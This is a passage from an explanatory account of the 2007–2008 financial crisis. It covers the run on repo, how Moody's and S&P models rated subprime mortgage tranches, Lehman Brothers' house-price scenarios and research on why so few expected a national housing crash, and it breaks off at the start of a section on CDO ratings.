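Some economists see the whole crisis as a larger version of what happened at AIG. On this view, financial firms had accepted AAA bonds without checking what lay behind them, much as the public accepts bank deposits, and then all stopped doing so at once. Gorton (2008), in *The Panic of 2007*, traced the panic to a loss of information, because subprime losses had spread through so many linked securities, off-balance-sheet companies and derivatives that nobody could tell where they were or how large they would be. Firms therefore had reason to distrust all such assets, even though most would turn out to be sound.

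Gorton and Metrick, in *Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo* (2012), found that the run took place in the market for sale and repurchase agreements, or repo. In a repo, a firm sells a bond for cash and promises to buy it back soon afterwards at a slightly higher price. In effect, it borrows money with the bond as security. Many of these bonds came from securitizations. Suppose a bank has borrowed $98 against a bond worth $100. If lenders become unsure of the bond and will lend only $80 against it, the bank must find $18 immediately, even though the homeowners behind the bond are still paying their mortgages. If thousands of lenders do the same, banks have to sell bonds while prices are falling, just as a bank without deposit insurance must sell its loans when depositors line up for their money.

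This account explains how credit losses of a few percent on AAA bonds could coincide with a collapse in lending. Timing also matters, because a bond that recovers by 2013 is of little use to a firm that needs cash in September 2008. But Ospina and Uhlig cite a study by Chernenko, Hanson and Sunderam of the holdings of insurance companies and mutual funds, which found that some investors had distinguished between AAA securitizations and understood that their risks could differ. The losses on CDOs were also real and concentrated in firms that borrowed heavily, so lenders had good reason to worry about those firms even if they could not tell which bonds would fail.

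## How did the rating models judge a pool of mortgages?

To rate a mortgage security, analysts forecast how much its pool of loans would lose on average and how much worse the losses could get in a bad economy. They used those forecasts to work out how much credit support each tranche needed for its rating. Moody's and S&P built different models, but both relied on records of how earlier loans had performed, and those records came mainly from years of rising house prices.

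### Moody's method for subprime pools

From 1996 until late 2006, Moody's analysts began a subprime rating with the characteristics of the loans, such as the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a percentage of the house's value. A borrower who owes $95,000 on a $100,000 house has less to lose by giving up the house than one who owes $80,000, and a foreclosure sale will cover less of the debt. In one example Moody's published, increasing the loan-to-value ratio by ten percentage points raised a pool's expected loss from 2.96 to 4.76 percent.

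The analysts then adjusted the expected loss for the lender, because two lenders' loans can look alike on paper but perform differently. The quality of the company that collects the payments and handles foreclosures could also raise or lower losses by 10 percent, according to a Moody's estimate reported by Ashcraft and Schuermann.

An expected loss is an average over good and bad futures, so it does not show how much protection a AAA tranche needs. Moody's analysts therefore also assumed a standard deviation, which measures how widely losses might vary around the average, and used the two numbers to draw a lognormal curve. On such a curve, losses never fall below zero, most outcomes are somewhat below the average, and a few rare ones are far above it. That shape is plausible for mortgage losses, but once the analysts had chosen the average and the standard deviation, the curve fixed the probability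 of every level of loss, including levels that nobody had seen.

The next step was to find each tranche's share of these losses. Moody's described the calculation in a method it published in November 1996, which the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, part of a later settlement with the company, quotes at length:

expected loss of a tranche = sum of (probability of each pool loss × dollars of that loss reaching the tranche) ÷ size of the tranche.

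Moody's converted the result into a reduction in the investor's yield and compared it with a table of the reductions allowed for each rating. If the reduction was too large for the rating the bank wanted, the tranche needed more credit support.

Excess spread, the interest left over each month, could supply part of that support. Analysts simulated the deal's monthly payments to find out how much. Ashcraft and Schuermann call this step very complicated and rather sensitive to its assumptions. A rating committee then reviewed the analysis and decided the rating.

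### What a wrong average does to a AAA tranche

The result depends strongly on the first forecast, as an invented example shows. Suppose analysts expect a pool to lose 5 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percent. If losses follow a lognormal curve, they have a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding 19.25 percent of the pool. Even without excess spread, a senior tranche with that much credit support has an expected loss of about 0.004 percent, which meets Moody's ten-year Aaa benchmark of 0.0055 percent.

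If the true average loss is 15 percent and the standard deviation is still half the average, losses exceed 19.25 percent about 22 percent of the time. Tripling the average makes the senior tranche more than two hundred times as likely to lose money, and its expected loss rises to about 1.9 percent. The table shows other cases for the same tranche.

| True average loss | True standard deviation | Chance that losses exceed 19.25% |
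|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| 7.5% | 3.75% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 5% | 5.2% |
| 15% | 7.5% | 22% |
| 5% | 5% | 2.1% |

Even an average of 7.5 percent makes the senior tranche riskier than an ordinary AA bond, which has a 0.89 percent chance of defaulting within ten years by Fitch's estimates. Analysts can also underestimate the risk when they get the average right. If the average is 5 percent but the standard deviation is 5 percent instead of 2.5, losses reach the senior tranche about twenty times as often as they expect.

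### Moody's shortcut for the lower tranches

In 2001 Moody's stopped calculating expected losses for subprime and other RMBS tranches below Aaa. According to the Justice Department, Moody's analysts began to use internal "tranching tools" instead. A rating committee supplied the pool's expected loss and the credit support required for Aaa, and a simple formula produced the credit support for each lower grade. Moody's had designed the tools to reproduce the ratings the older method would have produced.

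The formula did not account for the size of the tranche, which matters a great deal when a rating is supposed to measure expected loss. In the invented pool with a 5 percent average, two tranches could each have 10 percent credit support, with one covering the next 1 percent of pool losses and the other covering the next 5 percent. Both would have a 4.4 percent chance of losing something. But once losses reach the thin tranche they soon wipe it out, so its expected loss is about 3.6 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for the thick one. Moody's had internal rules requiring more support for thin tranches, but these did not involve calculating expected loss either.

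The tools also had a fixed rule that gave a tranche a B2 rating, well below investment grade, if its credit support equaled the pool's expected loss. This was too generous, because losses in the invented pool exceed the 5 percent average about 41 percent of the time, whereas Fitch put the ten-year default risk of a B bond at 27.67 percent. Excess spread would narrow that gap. But an internal Moody's memorandum of January 2007 conceded that treating a B2 rating and expected loss as interchangeable was "NOT correct", and advised staff to avoid doing so because the topic was "pretty sensitive".

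In October 2007 a senior manager wrote that a first check had found Moody's RMBS ratings to be "4 notches off", the distance from A2 to Baa3. Investors had little chance of noticing because Moody's, though it issued many updates and comments on its approach, published no new comprehensive method between 1996 and December 2008. The shortcut affected the thin tranches below Aaa, which CDO managers were buying in bulk, but did not directly affect the Aaa tranches.

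### A simulation with 1,250 economies

Moody's introduced a more elaborate model, M3, in 2003. It estimated a pool's losses in each of 1,250 economic scenarios, which differed in house prices, interest rates and unemployment, instead of drawing a curve from two numbers. According to the final report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, house prices rose by about 4 percent a year on average across the scenarios. Moody's and many others considered this reasonable.

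Moody's did not use M3 for subprime pools until late 2006, after most of the boom's subprime securities had been sold. It presented the subprime version, M3 Subprime, to the market that September. Earlier that year, one employee had warned about the older version, which was for prime loans. In an email listed in the hearing record of *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the employee wrote that failing to recalibrate it and fix the simulation would create "a growing number of inconsistencies", as had happened through most of 2004.

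Roger Stein, who led the group that developed M3 Subprime, described how they built it in a 2010 interview with staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, or FCIC. His group first estimated the relationships in the model from historical data. The model then predicted lower losses than Moody's mortgage analysts thought realistic, both on average and in the worst cases, so the group changed it until its predictions matched the analysts' views. They reduced the predicted share of borrowers who would pay off their loans early, weakened the link between rising house prices and early repayment, and increased the risk assigned to several loan types, including loans with weak documentation.

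For the Aaa level, Moody's also multiplied the highest loss among the 1,250 scenarios by a factor greater than two. If the highest loss was 10 percent, for example, a factor of 2.2 would give a stress loss of 22 percent, and an Aaa tranche would need enough protection to withstand it. Moody's chose the factor so that the results for a set of representative pools matched its analysts' estimates of an extreme loss. Stein said that the historical data "provided no guidance" on this point.

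The interviewer, Ryan Bubb, asked why Moody's needed a model if analysts' opinions determined the answer. Stein replied that history was a good guide to the relationships among early repayment, default and losses, even where it was a poor guide to their levels. The model also let Moody's rank thousands of deals consistently and show the market what drove its ratings. He doubted that more data would have helped much, because in later experiments historical data alone still could not produce large enough extreme losses, even when it included the crisis years.

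Stein's answer is persuasive on ranking, because a model can tell a riskier pool from a safer one even if it underestimates the losses on both. But the Aaa grade also implied a level of safety, and the 1,250 scenarios could not check that level independently of the analysts. If the analysts underestimated how bad a housing crash could be, their model did too. Nobody could show that the doubled worst loss, cautious as it looks, matched a benchmark of 0.0055 percent, because nobody could say how probable that loss was.

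### S&P's LEVELS model

S&P used a model called LEVELS, which S&P Global spells out as the Loan Evaluation and Estimate of Loss System. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's residential mortgage ratings from 1995 until he retired in 2005, described the model to the Senate's investigations subcommittee in *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010).

When Raiter arrived, S&P's analysts scored each loan by fixed rules and took the lender's word for the loan's general quality. In 1996 S&P replaced the rules with a statistical formula fitted to the records of about 250,000 loans. The formula calculated each loan's probability of default from characteristics such as the borrower's FICO score, a widely used measure of credit history. The bank that wanted a rating sent S&P a "tape", a data file with 85 or more facts about each of a thousand or even ten thousand loans. S&P's LEVELS model estimated the performance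 of every loan, added up the results, and calculated the credit support required for each tranche from AAA down to B.

S&P did not check whether the loan records on the tape were accurate. A committee then confirmed that the analysts had followed the right steps, but it did not vote on the result, whereas the committee's vote mattered a lot in corporate ratings. S&P's mortgage ratings therefore depended heavily on the quality of the formula, whose results were limited by the accuracy of the loan records.

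S&P had no records of how individual loans had performed, though Raiter had assumed when he joined that the rating agencies owned enormous amounts of data. S&P got the data for the 1996 model from its customers, the companies whose bonds it rated, and later bought more from vendors.

S&P introduced a new version of its model in late 2002 or early 2003, based on about 650,000 loans. By then it had collected records of about 2.8 million loans for the next version. Early in 2004 its analysts finished a preliminary analysis of the larger set, which suggested that the model in use underestimated the risk of some Alt-A and subprime loans. S&P did not adjust that model until March 2005. As far as Raiter knew, it never introduced a version based on the 2.8 million loans. His group had asked for money to develop one in the budgets for 2003, 2004 and 2005, and management refused each time without giving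 a reason. The number of ratings his group produced had grown five- or sixfold since 1995, but its staff had not grown comparably.

An S&P email from March 2005, listed in the same *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* hearing record, supports his account of the delay. Its writer complained that S&P could have released LEVELS 6.0 months earlier if staff had not had to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share". According to the email, S&P's tests showed that credit support needed to rise for the B and BB tranches of subprime deals and for the B, BB and BBB tranches of Alt-A deals. The writer did not list the AAA tranches. S&P had therefore found the weakness near the bottom of the structure, where losses were later worst.

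Raiter believed that the larger model would have changed the market. If S&P had adopted it in late 2004 or early 2005, he argued, the worst loans would have needed so much credit support that securitizing them would have been unprofitable. This may be too optimistic. S&P's tests pointed to higher support for the lower tranches, which made up a small part of each deal, and a bank unhappy with S&P's terms could have gone to another agency. The extra loans also came from the same benign years as the old ones.

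### What the loan records could not show

House prices affect whether a borrower's financial trouble is recorded as a default. Suppose a borrower loses her job while owing $190,000 on a house that has risen in value from $200,000 to $250,000. She can sell the house or refinance, and the lender gets all its money back. As Stein put it in the FCIC interview, "if a loan prepays, it can't default". If the house has instead fallen to $160,000, she can do neither, so she defaults and the lender loses at least $30,000. The database records a loss only in the second case, even though the borrower, the loan and the lost job are the same in both.

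A formula fitted to years of rising house prices can therefore make risky borrowers look fairly safe. It will still tend to rank borrowers correctly, because those with poor credit scores default more often than those with good scores in most conditions. But it underestimates how much all their default rates would rise together if refinancing became impossible. Collecting more loans from the same years does little to fix this. S&P's unused data set contained 2.8 million loans, but the borrowers had all lived through much the same economy, so the loans amounted to only a few observations for judging a national housing crash.

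The records were also limited for the loan types that grew fastest. The Senate subcommittee concluded in its report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, that from 2004 to 2007 both agencies' models relied on inadequate data for high-risk mortgages, such as subprime, interest-only and option adjustable-rate loans. An interest-only loan lets the borrower postpone repaying principal for some years, after which the monthly payment jumps. A database can't show how many borrowers will fail to make the higher payment until enough of these loans have reached that point.

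Rosengren (2007), then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, similarly said in October 2007 that the limited history of subprime lending on such a scale made it hard to judge how defaults would respond to a change in the economy. He considered it even more important that people generally assumed house prices would keep rising nationally.

Another difficulty was that mortgage ratings, unlike corporate ratings, rested on an explicit forecast of the economy. Ashcraft and Schuermann point out that when the housing market improves, the forecast loss falls and a AAA tranche needs less credit support. When the market weakens, the agency has to require more. This makes lending cheaper in a boom and more expensive in a slump, which can amplify the housing cycle. It also leaves deals that close just before a downturn with the least protection.

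### New models and old ratings

When an agency improved its model, it normally applied the new version only to new deals. According to Raiter, one group at S&P rated new securities with LEVELS, while a separate group, called surveillance, monitored existing ones by its own criteria. The surveillance manager refused to use the rating model, and senior executives opposed re-rating old deals because it would make ratings more volatile and might cost S&P revenue.

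Investors get some value from stable ratings, and many would be annoyed if an agency changed thousands of them after every technical revision. But when a revision finds a whole class of loans riskier than before, that finding applies to old deals too. After S&P adjusted LEVELS in March 2005, a subprime deal from 2004 could keep a rating that an identical new deal would not have received. Raiter thought it should have been obvious by then that some of the 2004 bonds lacked the protection their ratings required. He argued that if surveillance had re-rated them, the first warnings and downgrades would have come in 2005, two years before the mass downgrades, and might have made investors less willing to buy similar bonds.

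The Senate subcommittee reached a harsher conclusion about both agencies in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. It found that by 2006, Moody's and S&P knew their RMBS and CDO ratings were inaccurate and had revised their models, but did not use the revised models to re-evaluate existing securities. This delayed thousands of downgrades. The emails and Raiter's testimony support the finding that staff knew of specific errors, but they are weaker evidence that anyone at the agencies foresaw the scale of the losses, since even the revised models drew on the same history.

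### The forecast of April 2007

In April 2007 Moody's projected that the subprime pools of 2006 would lose 6 to 8 percent, which suggests that it did not foresee the losses that followed. In a deal like New Century's, excess spread would have absorbed part of a loss that size, and the rest would have fallen mainly on the BBB tranches and those below them.

Actual losses were much higher than Moody's had projected. Ospina and Uhlig found that subprime bonds lost 10 percent on average, but that figure includes the better years before 2006. It also understates losses on the loans themselves, because it excludes those that excess spread had already covered. Moody's began its mass downgrades less than three months after making the projection.

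### The agencies' defence

Moody's told its critics that it had noticed lending standards slipping, had said so publicly, and had demanded more protection. In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, McDaniel and Yoshizawa (2010) told the Senate subcommittee that the company had commented on looser lending and rising house prices from 2003 onward. McDaniel was the chief executive of Moody's parent company, and Yoshizawa ran its derivatives group. They cited reports from 2004 to 2006 on the subprime market, the payment increases that borrowers with adjustable rates would face, and the shrinking difference between Alt-A and subprime loans. In January 2007 Moody's published a special report on the rise in early defaults.

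They also said that Moody's had steadily raised its loss expectations for subprime pools between 2003 and 2006. Elsewhere, Moody's put the increase at about 30 percent for both expected losses and credit support. In the invented pool, 30 percent more credit support would raise the senior tranche's protection from 19.25 to about 25 percent. If the true average loss were 15 percent, the chance of a breach would fall substantially, from 22 to about 9 percent, but the tranche would still be far from AAA. The extra protection also makes a bond safer only if the risk of the loans behind it has risen by less than 30 percent. The warnings were similarly limited, because an investor who read them could reasonably assume that Moody's had already allowed for the problem, since it kept giving new deals the same top rating.

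The agencies also argued that nobody could have predicted the crash from past data. Moody's (2007) told the Senate Banking Committee in September 2007 that more aggressive lending, slowing house prices, and a sudden lack of refinancing had combined in an unusual way. But these were hardly independent. Once house prices stop rising, borrowers with little equity find it harder to refinance, and the weakest loans go bad first.

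*Rating agencies defend subprime role before Congress*, a Risk.net article, quotes Moody's executive Michael Kanef as saying that most subprime loans made from 2002 to 2005 had so far performed as well as earlier ones or better. That was true at the time, but those borrowers had benefited from several years of rising house prices. More than half of the AAA subprime debt issued in 2005 later fell to junk.

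McDaniel and Yoshizawa said that the 2006 loans at first performed as Moody's expected, much like subprime loans in the downturn of 2000 and 2001. They said that only data from the second quarter of 2007 made it clear that the loans might do worse. This is hard to reconcile with Moody's record, because Moody's had begun to downgrade 2006 subprime securities in November 2006.

Their best evidence was about the Aaa tranches. They said that more than half of the mortgages in a 2006 subprime pool would have to default, and recover only half of the home's appraised value, before an Aaa bond lost any money. The New Century deal roughly fits this claim. If a loan equals 80 percent of the home's appraised value, a sale at half that value leaves 37.5 percent of the debt unpaid. If half of the pool defaults this way, the pool loses 18.75 percent, slightly less than the 20.65 percent credit support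 of the AAA tranches. Support of this size mostly covered the losses, unlike the thinner support in Alt-A deals.

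## Why did so few people expect house prices to fall nationwide?

Most of the people who bought, sold and analysed mortgage securities were as optimistic about house prices as the rating agencies. In *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012), Foote, Gerardi and Willen, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Boston and Atlanta, treat that optimism as the main cause of the crisis. They argue that investors knew how badly subprime loans would perform if house prices fell, and bought the bonds because they thought a fall unlikely. They reject the popular account that mortgage insiders knew the loans were bad and sold them to investors who didn't.

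### Five scenarios from Lehman Brothers

Their main evidence is a table that the investment bank Lehman Brothers published in August 2005. For a pool of subprime loans from the second half of that year, the bank's analysts predicted the losses under five paths for house prices and gave each path a probability.

| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Predicted loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
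| Aggressive | Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| (unnamed) | Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results gives the average loss an investor should have expected:

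0.15 × 1.4 + 0.15 × 3.2 + 0.50 × 5.6 + 0.15 × 11.1 + 0.05 × 17.1 = 6.0 percent.

Earlier subprime deals had typically lost between 1 and 6 percent, and at that level even the lower-rated tranches were profitable. Giving the worse scenarios more weight raises the expected loss. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the base case to the meltdown adds 1.15 points. Equal weights on all five scenarios give an expected loss of 7.7 percent, and putting 30 percent on each of the last three and 5 percent on each of the first two gives 10.4 percent.

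The "meltdown" scenario, with three years of 5 percent declines, implied a total fall of about 14 percent, which was milder than what happened. Mark Zandi, chief economist of the research firm Economy.com, told staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that prices had fallen 30 percent from their peak, according to a summary of the interview (Simendinger 2010, *Memorandum for the Record*). Extending a straight line through Lehman's last two scenarios to a 30 percent fall gives a loss of about 24 percent. Foote and colleagues cite a 2012 forecast that deals containing mostly loans from the second half of 2005 would eventually lose about 22 percent.

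Lehman's analysts had therefore judged the link between house prices and losses well, as had analysts at other banks. The Swiss bank UBS subtitled a September 2005 presentation "Its (Almost) All About Home Prices". JPMorgan's analysts had not seen a national fall, but they estimated the effect of weak prices by comparing losses on 2003 loans across metropolitan areas. This undermines part of the agencies' defence, because Lehman's analysts had never observed a national crash either and still produced a usable estimate of what one would do to a subprime pool.

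Some of the ratings look too generous even on Lehman's own probabilities. Its analysts expected flat prices to cause write-offs in the lowest-rated tranches of subprime deals, and they put the chance of flat or falling prices at 20 percent, well above Fitch's ten-year default estimates for BB and BBB bonds. The AAA ratings are easier to defend. In the New Century deal, a loss of 17.1 percent would have wiped out the BBB and A tranches, unless excess spread covered much of it, but would not have reached the AAA tranches. Other deals had less protection, and Foote and colleagues describe the meltdown as the only scenario that threatened any AAA tranche. Lehman gave the meltdown a 5 percent chance, still far above Fitch's default estimate of 0.19 percent for a AAA bond.

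### Whether the optimism was sincere

JPMorgan's analysts stayed hopeful long after house prices had started to fall. In December 2006 they reported "early stabilization signs", and in March 2007 they reported "continued stabilization". Their headline on 20 September 2007 was "Near bottom on HPA" (house price appreciation). Six weeks later it was "UGLY! Double digit declines in August and September". What the bank told its clients may differ from what its staff believed, because a bank that sells mortgage bonds has a reason to publish cheerful forecasts.

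Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, looked for evidence of people's private beliefs in what they did with their own money. From the 1,760 people registered for the securitization industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006, they sampled 400 who worked with mortgages. Most were vice presidents, managing directors and other mid-level managers at banks, lenders and investment firms. They compared this group with 400 analysts who covered large listed companies other than homebuilders, and 400 lawyers who did not practise real estate law. Public records showed which homes each person bought and sold from 2000 to 2010.

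If the managers had foreseen a crash, they could have sold their homes in 2004 to 2006, or at least avoided buying more. Instead, in each of those years they were less likely than the stock analysts to sell a home without replacing it. In 2005 they made 12.1 purchases of a second or more expensive home for every 100 homeowners in the group, compared with 7.0 for the stock analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. After adjusting for age and for whether people already owned several homes, the gap with the stock analysts was 6.8 purchases per 100 and statistically significant. The gap with the lawyers was smaller and not significant.

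The purchases also turned out badly. Cheng and colleagues compared each person's return on housing with the return from keeping whatever homes that person owned in 2000. Buying and selling homes lowered the securitization managers' returns by 3.8 percentage points, about twice as much as in either comparison group. The reduction was 7.2 points for managers who issued or sold the securities and 1.6 points for those on the buying side. If the sellers had known a housing crash was coming, they should have done better than their customers.

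Among managers whose income appears in mortgage records, average income at purchase also rose, from $246,000 in 2000–2003 to $339,000 in 2004–2006, a larger increase than among the stock analysts. This may explain some of the extra buying, but a higher income is a poor reason to buy a second home just before an expected crash. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see people's other investments, so some managers may have bought homes while betting against housing through those investments. The managers were also unlikely to be subprime borrowers, so a manager could have thought the loans in a deal were terrible and still have expected his own house to gain value.

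The study is therefore good evidence that securitization managers as a group did not foresee a broad housing crash. It does not show that they thought the loans were sound, or that none of them saw the danger.

### The forecasts of a national fall

By 2005, there were published reasons to doubt the boom. The economist Robert Shiller had compiled house prices back to 1890, trying to follow the same or similar houses over time. *Bubbles and the real price of housing* (2005), an August post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, drew attention to his finding that prices had been roughly stable for a century after adjusting for inflation. Shiller calculated that they had risen less than 1 percent a year from 1890 to 2004. By that standard, Lehman's base case of 5 percent a year before inflation was optimistic, and its 8 and 11 percent cases were, in Foote and colleagues' words, "almost euphoric".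 John Paulson, a hedge fund manager who bet against mortgage bonds, used a similar comparison to conclude that prices would have to fall almost 40 percent to return to their trend.

In *The Price of Housing in the United States, 1890–2006*, Lyons, Shertzer and colleagues (2026) built annual price and rent series from 2.7 million newspaper listings. They found that prices grew faster between 1953 and 1987 than earlier series had shown, and that real prices in 2006 were almost four times their 1890 level. An investor with these data would have had less reason to think that real house prices always return to the same level. But the rise averages only about 1.2 percent a year, which does not support Lehman's optimistic cases. The new series also show that annual rent fell from about 8 percent of a home's price in the early twentieth century to 3 percent by 2006.

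Long-run trends can suggest that house prices are high, but not when they will fall. In October 2006 Economy.com, which Moody's parent company had bought the previous year, predicted that the national median price of existing homes would fall 3.6 percent in 2007, according to FloorDaily's *Existing Home Prices to Drop 3.6% in 2007* (2006). The study covered 379 metropolitan areas and predicted declines in more than a third of them. It expected prices to fall from their peak by 18.6 percent in Cape Coral, Florida, and 17.2 percent in Reno, Nevada, with declines in some areas lasting until 2008 or 2009. Builder's *American Pipe Dream* quotes the property publication *Realty Times* as complaining that the study "recalls the Dark Ages for the national economy".

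Economy.com was gloomier than most forecasters, but by then many no longer expected prices to rise. *Housing Slowdown Takes Its Toll* (Izzo, 2006) reported a September *Wall Street Journal* survey in which 25 of 48 economists predicted that national prices would be flat or lower in 2007. The average forecast was a rise of 0.43 percent. Fannie Mae's chief economist thought prices might fall 2 to 3 percent by the middle of 2007 and not rise again until 2009.

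By late 2006, a small national decline was a respectable forecast, but hardly anyone predicted a large one. Zandi did not expect a crash. He argued that most homeowners had sizable equity and were unlikely to default, so banks would not have to dump houses on the market, Fletcher (2006) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that October. Economy.com then lowered its forecast as prices weakened. Its predicted national fall grew to 6.6 percent by June 2007 and 7.7 percent by September, according to the finance blog Calculated Risk (2007), but even the September figure was only about a quarter of the eventual decline.

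Even a small fall should have worried owners of subprime bonds, because Lehman's table put losses at 5.6 percent if prices rose 5 percent a year and 11.1 percent if they stayed flat. Yet in April 2007 Moody's projected losses of 6 to 8 percent on the 2006 pools, close to Lehman's figure for rising prices, although its sister company had been predicting a national decline for six months. The comparison is loose because Moody's and Lehman used different models and different loans, but it suggests that one part of a corporate group could forecast falling prices without another part fully accounting for them in its loss projections.

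### Why a crash seemed so unlikely

Zandi told the commission's staff that house prices had not fallen nationally since the Great Depression, and that no one expected another. Prices had dropped in some regions since then, such as California, but not everywhere at once. People therefore thought of housing as a collection of local markets, which made a pool of loans from many states look safe.

The postwar record of no nationwide fall in house prices was weaker evidence than it appeared. Suppose a national fall has a 5 percent chance of beginning each year, independent of other years. There would still be about a 5 percent chance of going 60 years without one, so the record was not enough to rule out a risk that large with confidence. Over five years, that risk would amount to a 23 percent chance of a national fall. House prices also move in long cycles, so 60 years of history contain far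 fewer than 60 independent tests.

Several good years also made cautious forecasters look foolish. According to Simendinger, Zandi said that people who questioned the boom once or twice and turned out wrong lost their credibility. He thought something similar had happened to the agencies. If an analyst rated bonds cautiously in 2004 and almost nobody defaulted in 2005, the ratings looked too strict, and after another good year investors pressed harder for looser ones. Zandi did not work on ratings and called this only his sense of what had happened, but good years can mislead people this way. A rare disaster is absent from most years even when the risk is high, so each quiet year is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

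Some firms also relied on a price index poorly suited to their loans. This index, from the federal regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, was free but left out homes bought with subprime and Alt-A loans. In late 2005 it began to diverge from the Case-Shiller index, which Shiller had helped create. Zandi rebuilt his models in early 2006 and advised most of his clients to use Case-Shiller. Some kept the free index, and he said the investment bank Bear Stearns objected to the cost of Case-Shiller data. He also said the institutions that kept the free index were the ones that no longer existed. Zandi was recalling these events after the crash, and he had a business relationship with Case-Shiller.

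Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny proposed a more general theory, which Cheng and colleagues cite as one explanation of how distorted beliefs contributed to the crisis. In this theory, investors want safe assets but don't consider certain unlikely outcomes. Banks create securities that are safe in every outcome the investors do consider. Because nobody charges for the neglected risk, banks sell more of these securities than they otherwise could, and the extra credit helps raise house prices. When bad news draws attention to the neglected outcome, many investors realize at the same time that their securities are riskier than they wanted.

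Leaving out the worst scenario can barely change the expected loss but greatly understate the risk of a senior bond. In Lehman's table, dropping the meltdown and scaling up the other probabilities to total 100 percent lowers the expected loss only from 6.0 to 5.4 percent. But the tranches just below AAA then look almost riskless, because the meltdown is the only scenario that seriously damages them.

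The table also counts against the simplest version of the theory, since Lehman's analysts had considered a national fall and given it a probability. They did not list a fall twice as deep. Foote and colleagues write that economists have no choice but to "plead ignorance" about why such beliefs took hold in the 2000s rather than at some other time.

### Whether easy credit created the optimism

The main objection to Foote and colleagues is that they may have cause and effect the wrong way round, because easier credit may itself have driven up house prices. The economists Atif Mian and Amir Sufi are prominent defenders of this view, and the FCIC's final report similarly concluded that a flood of mortgage money had helped push prices to their 2006 peak. In a 2009 paper, Mian and Sufi also suggested that lenders who planned to sell their loans had taken too little care over them, and that investors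 had not noticed.

A family that can borrow $300,000 instead of $200,000 can bid more for the same house, and if many families can do so, prices rise. Higher prices keep defaults low, which encourages lenders to lend more. If this is right, investors' own money partly produced the good record that reassured them, and that record was bound to get worse once they stopped lending.

Foote and colleagues reply that buyers who suspect a seller of hiding defects normally pay less or walk away, as someone might when offered a used car with a broken odometer. If investors had worried about careless lending, mortgage credit should have shrunk. Journalists had been warning since 1990 that lenders were passing questionable loans to investors. The risky loan types weren't new either. About a third of California's new mortgages in 1996 were option ARMs, and in 1990 between 30 and 35 percent of the loans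 Fannie Mae insured had little or no documentation. Since these products had existed for years without a national boom, Foote and colleagues think rising expectations for house prices explain why investors suddenly wanted so many of them.

They also argue that if easier credit had caused the boom, credit would have had to tighten suddenly to cause the crash, and they find no such tightening in down payments. In Massachusetts, a larger share of buyers put down less than 5 percent in 2011 than in any year before the crisis. But this evidence covers only one state and one measure of credit. The collapse of subprime lenders in early 2007 did cut off credit to many borrowers, even if others could still buy with little money down.

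Their evidence makes it hard to argue that a new loan product or a change in the law started the boom, but it is much weaker against the view that credit amplified the boom. They partly accept that view, writing that securitization may have allowed speculation on a scale that a less efficient financial system could not have sustained. A research review by Garriga and Hedlund, in *Crises in the Housing Market*, also gives credit conditions a major role in booms and busts, but attributes most long-run price growth to incomes, population and similar forces. Expectations and credit probably reinforced each other, which would make it hard to determine how much each contributed.

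### How much of the boom was justified

House prices later recovered, so some of the optimism may have been reasonable. Real prices rose by nearly 80 percent between 1997 and 2006, lost more than two-thirds of that gain by 2012, and then grew steadily until 2019 (Chodorow-Reich, Guren and McQuade, 2022, *The 2000s Housing Cycle With 2020 Hindsight*). Places with the largest booms tended to have the deepest busts and the strongest recoveries, and their prices still grew the most over the whole period.

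The study then tests whether lasting differences between cities could account for this pattern. It uses measures such as predicted wage growth, climate, the supply of buildable land, attitudes to regulation and the movement of graduates into city centres. Together these explain nearly 60 percent of the variation in price growth among cities from 1997 to 2019. This figure covers only differences between cities, so it does not mean that 60 percent of the national boom was justified.

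Chodorow-Reich and colleagues allow for a bubble. In their model, a real improvement in a city's prospects starts the boom, and people then overreact to the good news. In the quarter of cities with the fastest long-run price growth, people's estimate of the rate of improvement climbs from 1.5 percent a year to more than 9 percent, when the true rate is about 5 percent. Once people start to revise their beliefs, prices fall, foreclosed homes flood the market, and prices drop below their long-run level. The model reproduces this cycle well in the fast-growing cities. In the quarter with the slowest growth, it produces a boom only about a fifth as large as the real one, possibly because it leaves out national lenders and the spread of optimism between cities.

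Home buyers seem to have overreacted in a similar way. In a 2006 survey that the study uses, buyers in a few counties, mostly in fast-growing areas, expected prices to rise about 5 percent a year after inflation over the next decade. Prices in the fastest-growing cities rose about 3.5 percent a year from 1997 to 2019. Some of the gap may be due to buyers misunderstanding the survey question, which the researchers later reworded.

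Foote and colleagues call borrowers' decisions rational given their beliefs about prices. The economist Brad DeLong objected in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2015) that ordinary home buyers had nowhere to get sound beliefs about prices. He questioned a system in which households bet several times their net worth in a market where they could never be the best-informed party. In his view, similar mistakes by professional investors did not excuse the regulators. His objection is mainly about who should have prevented the damage, and it is compatible with the claim that shared optimism caused it.

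The later recovery in house prices also does little to show that investors in mortgage bonds were right. A homeowner who kept up the payments could wait until 2019 for the price to come back, but a bond took its loss as soon as a foreclosed house was sold.

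## Why did AAA slices of repackaged mortgage bonds fail?

The belief that house prices would not fall nationwide cost CDO holders far more than holders of ordinary mortgage securities. The AAA tranches of mortgage CDOs were backed by thin, lower-rated slices of many mortgage pools. One housing crash could wipe out nearly all of those slices, but the agencies rated CDOs as if the slices were largely separate risks.

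### How an agency rated a CDO

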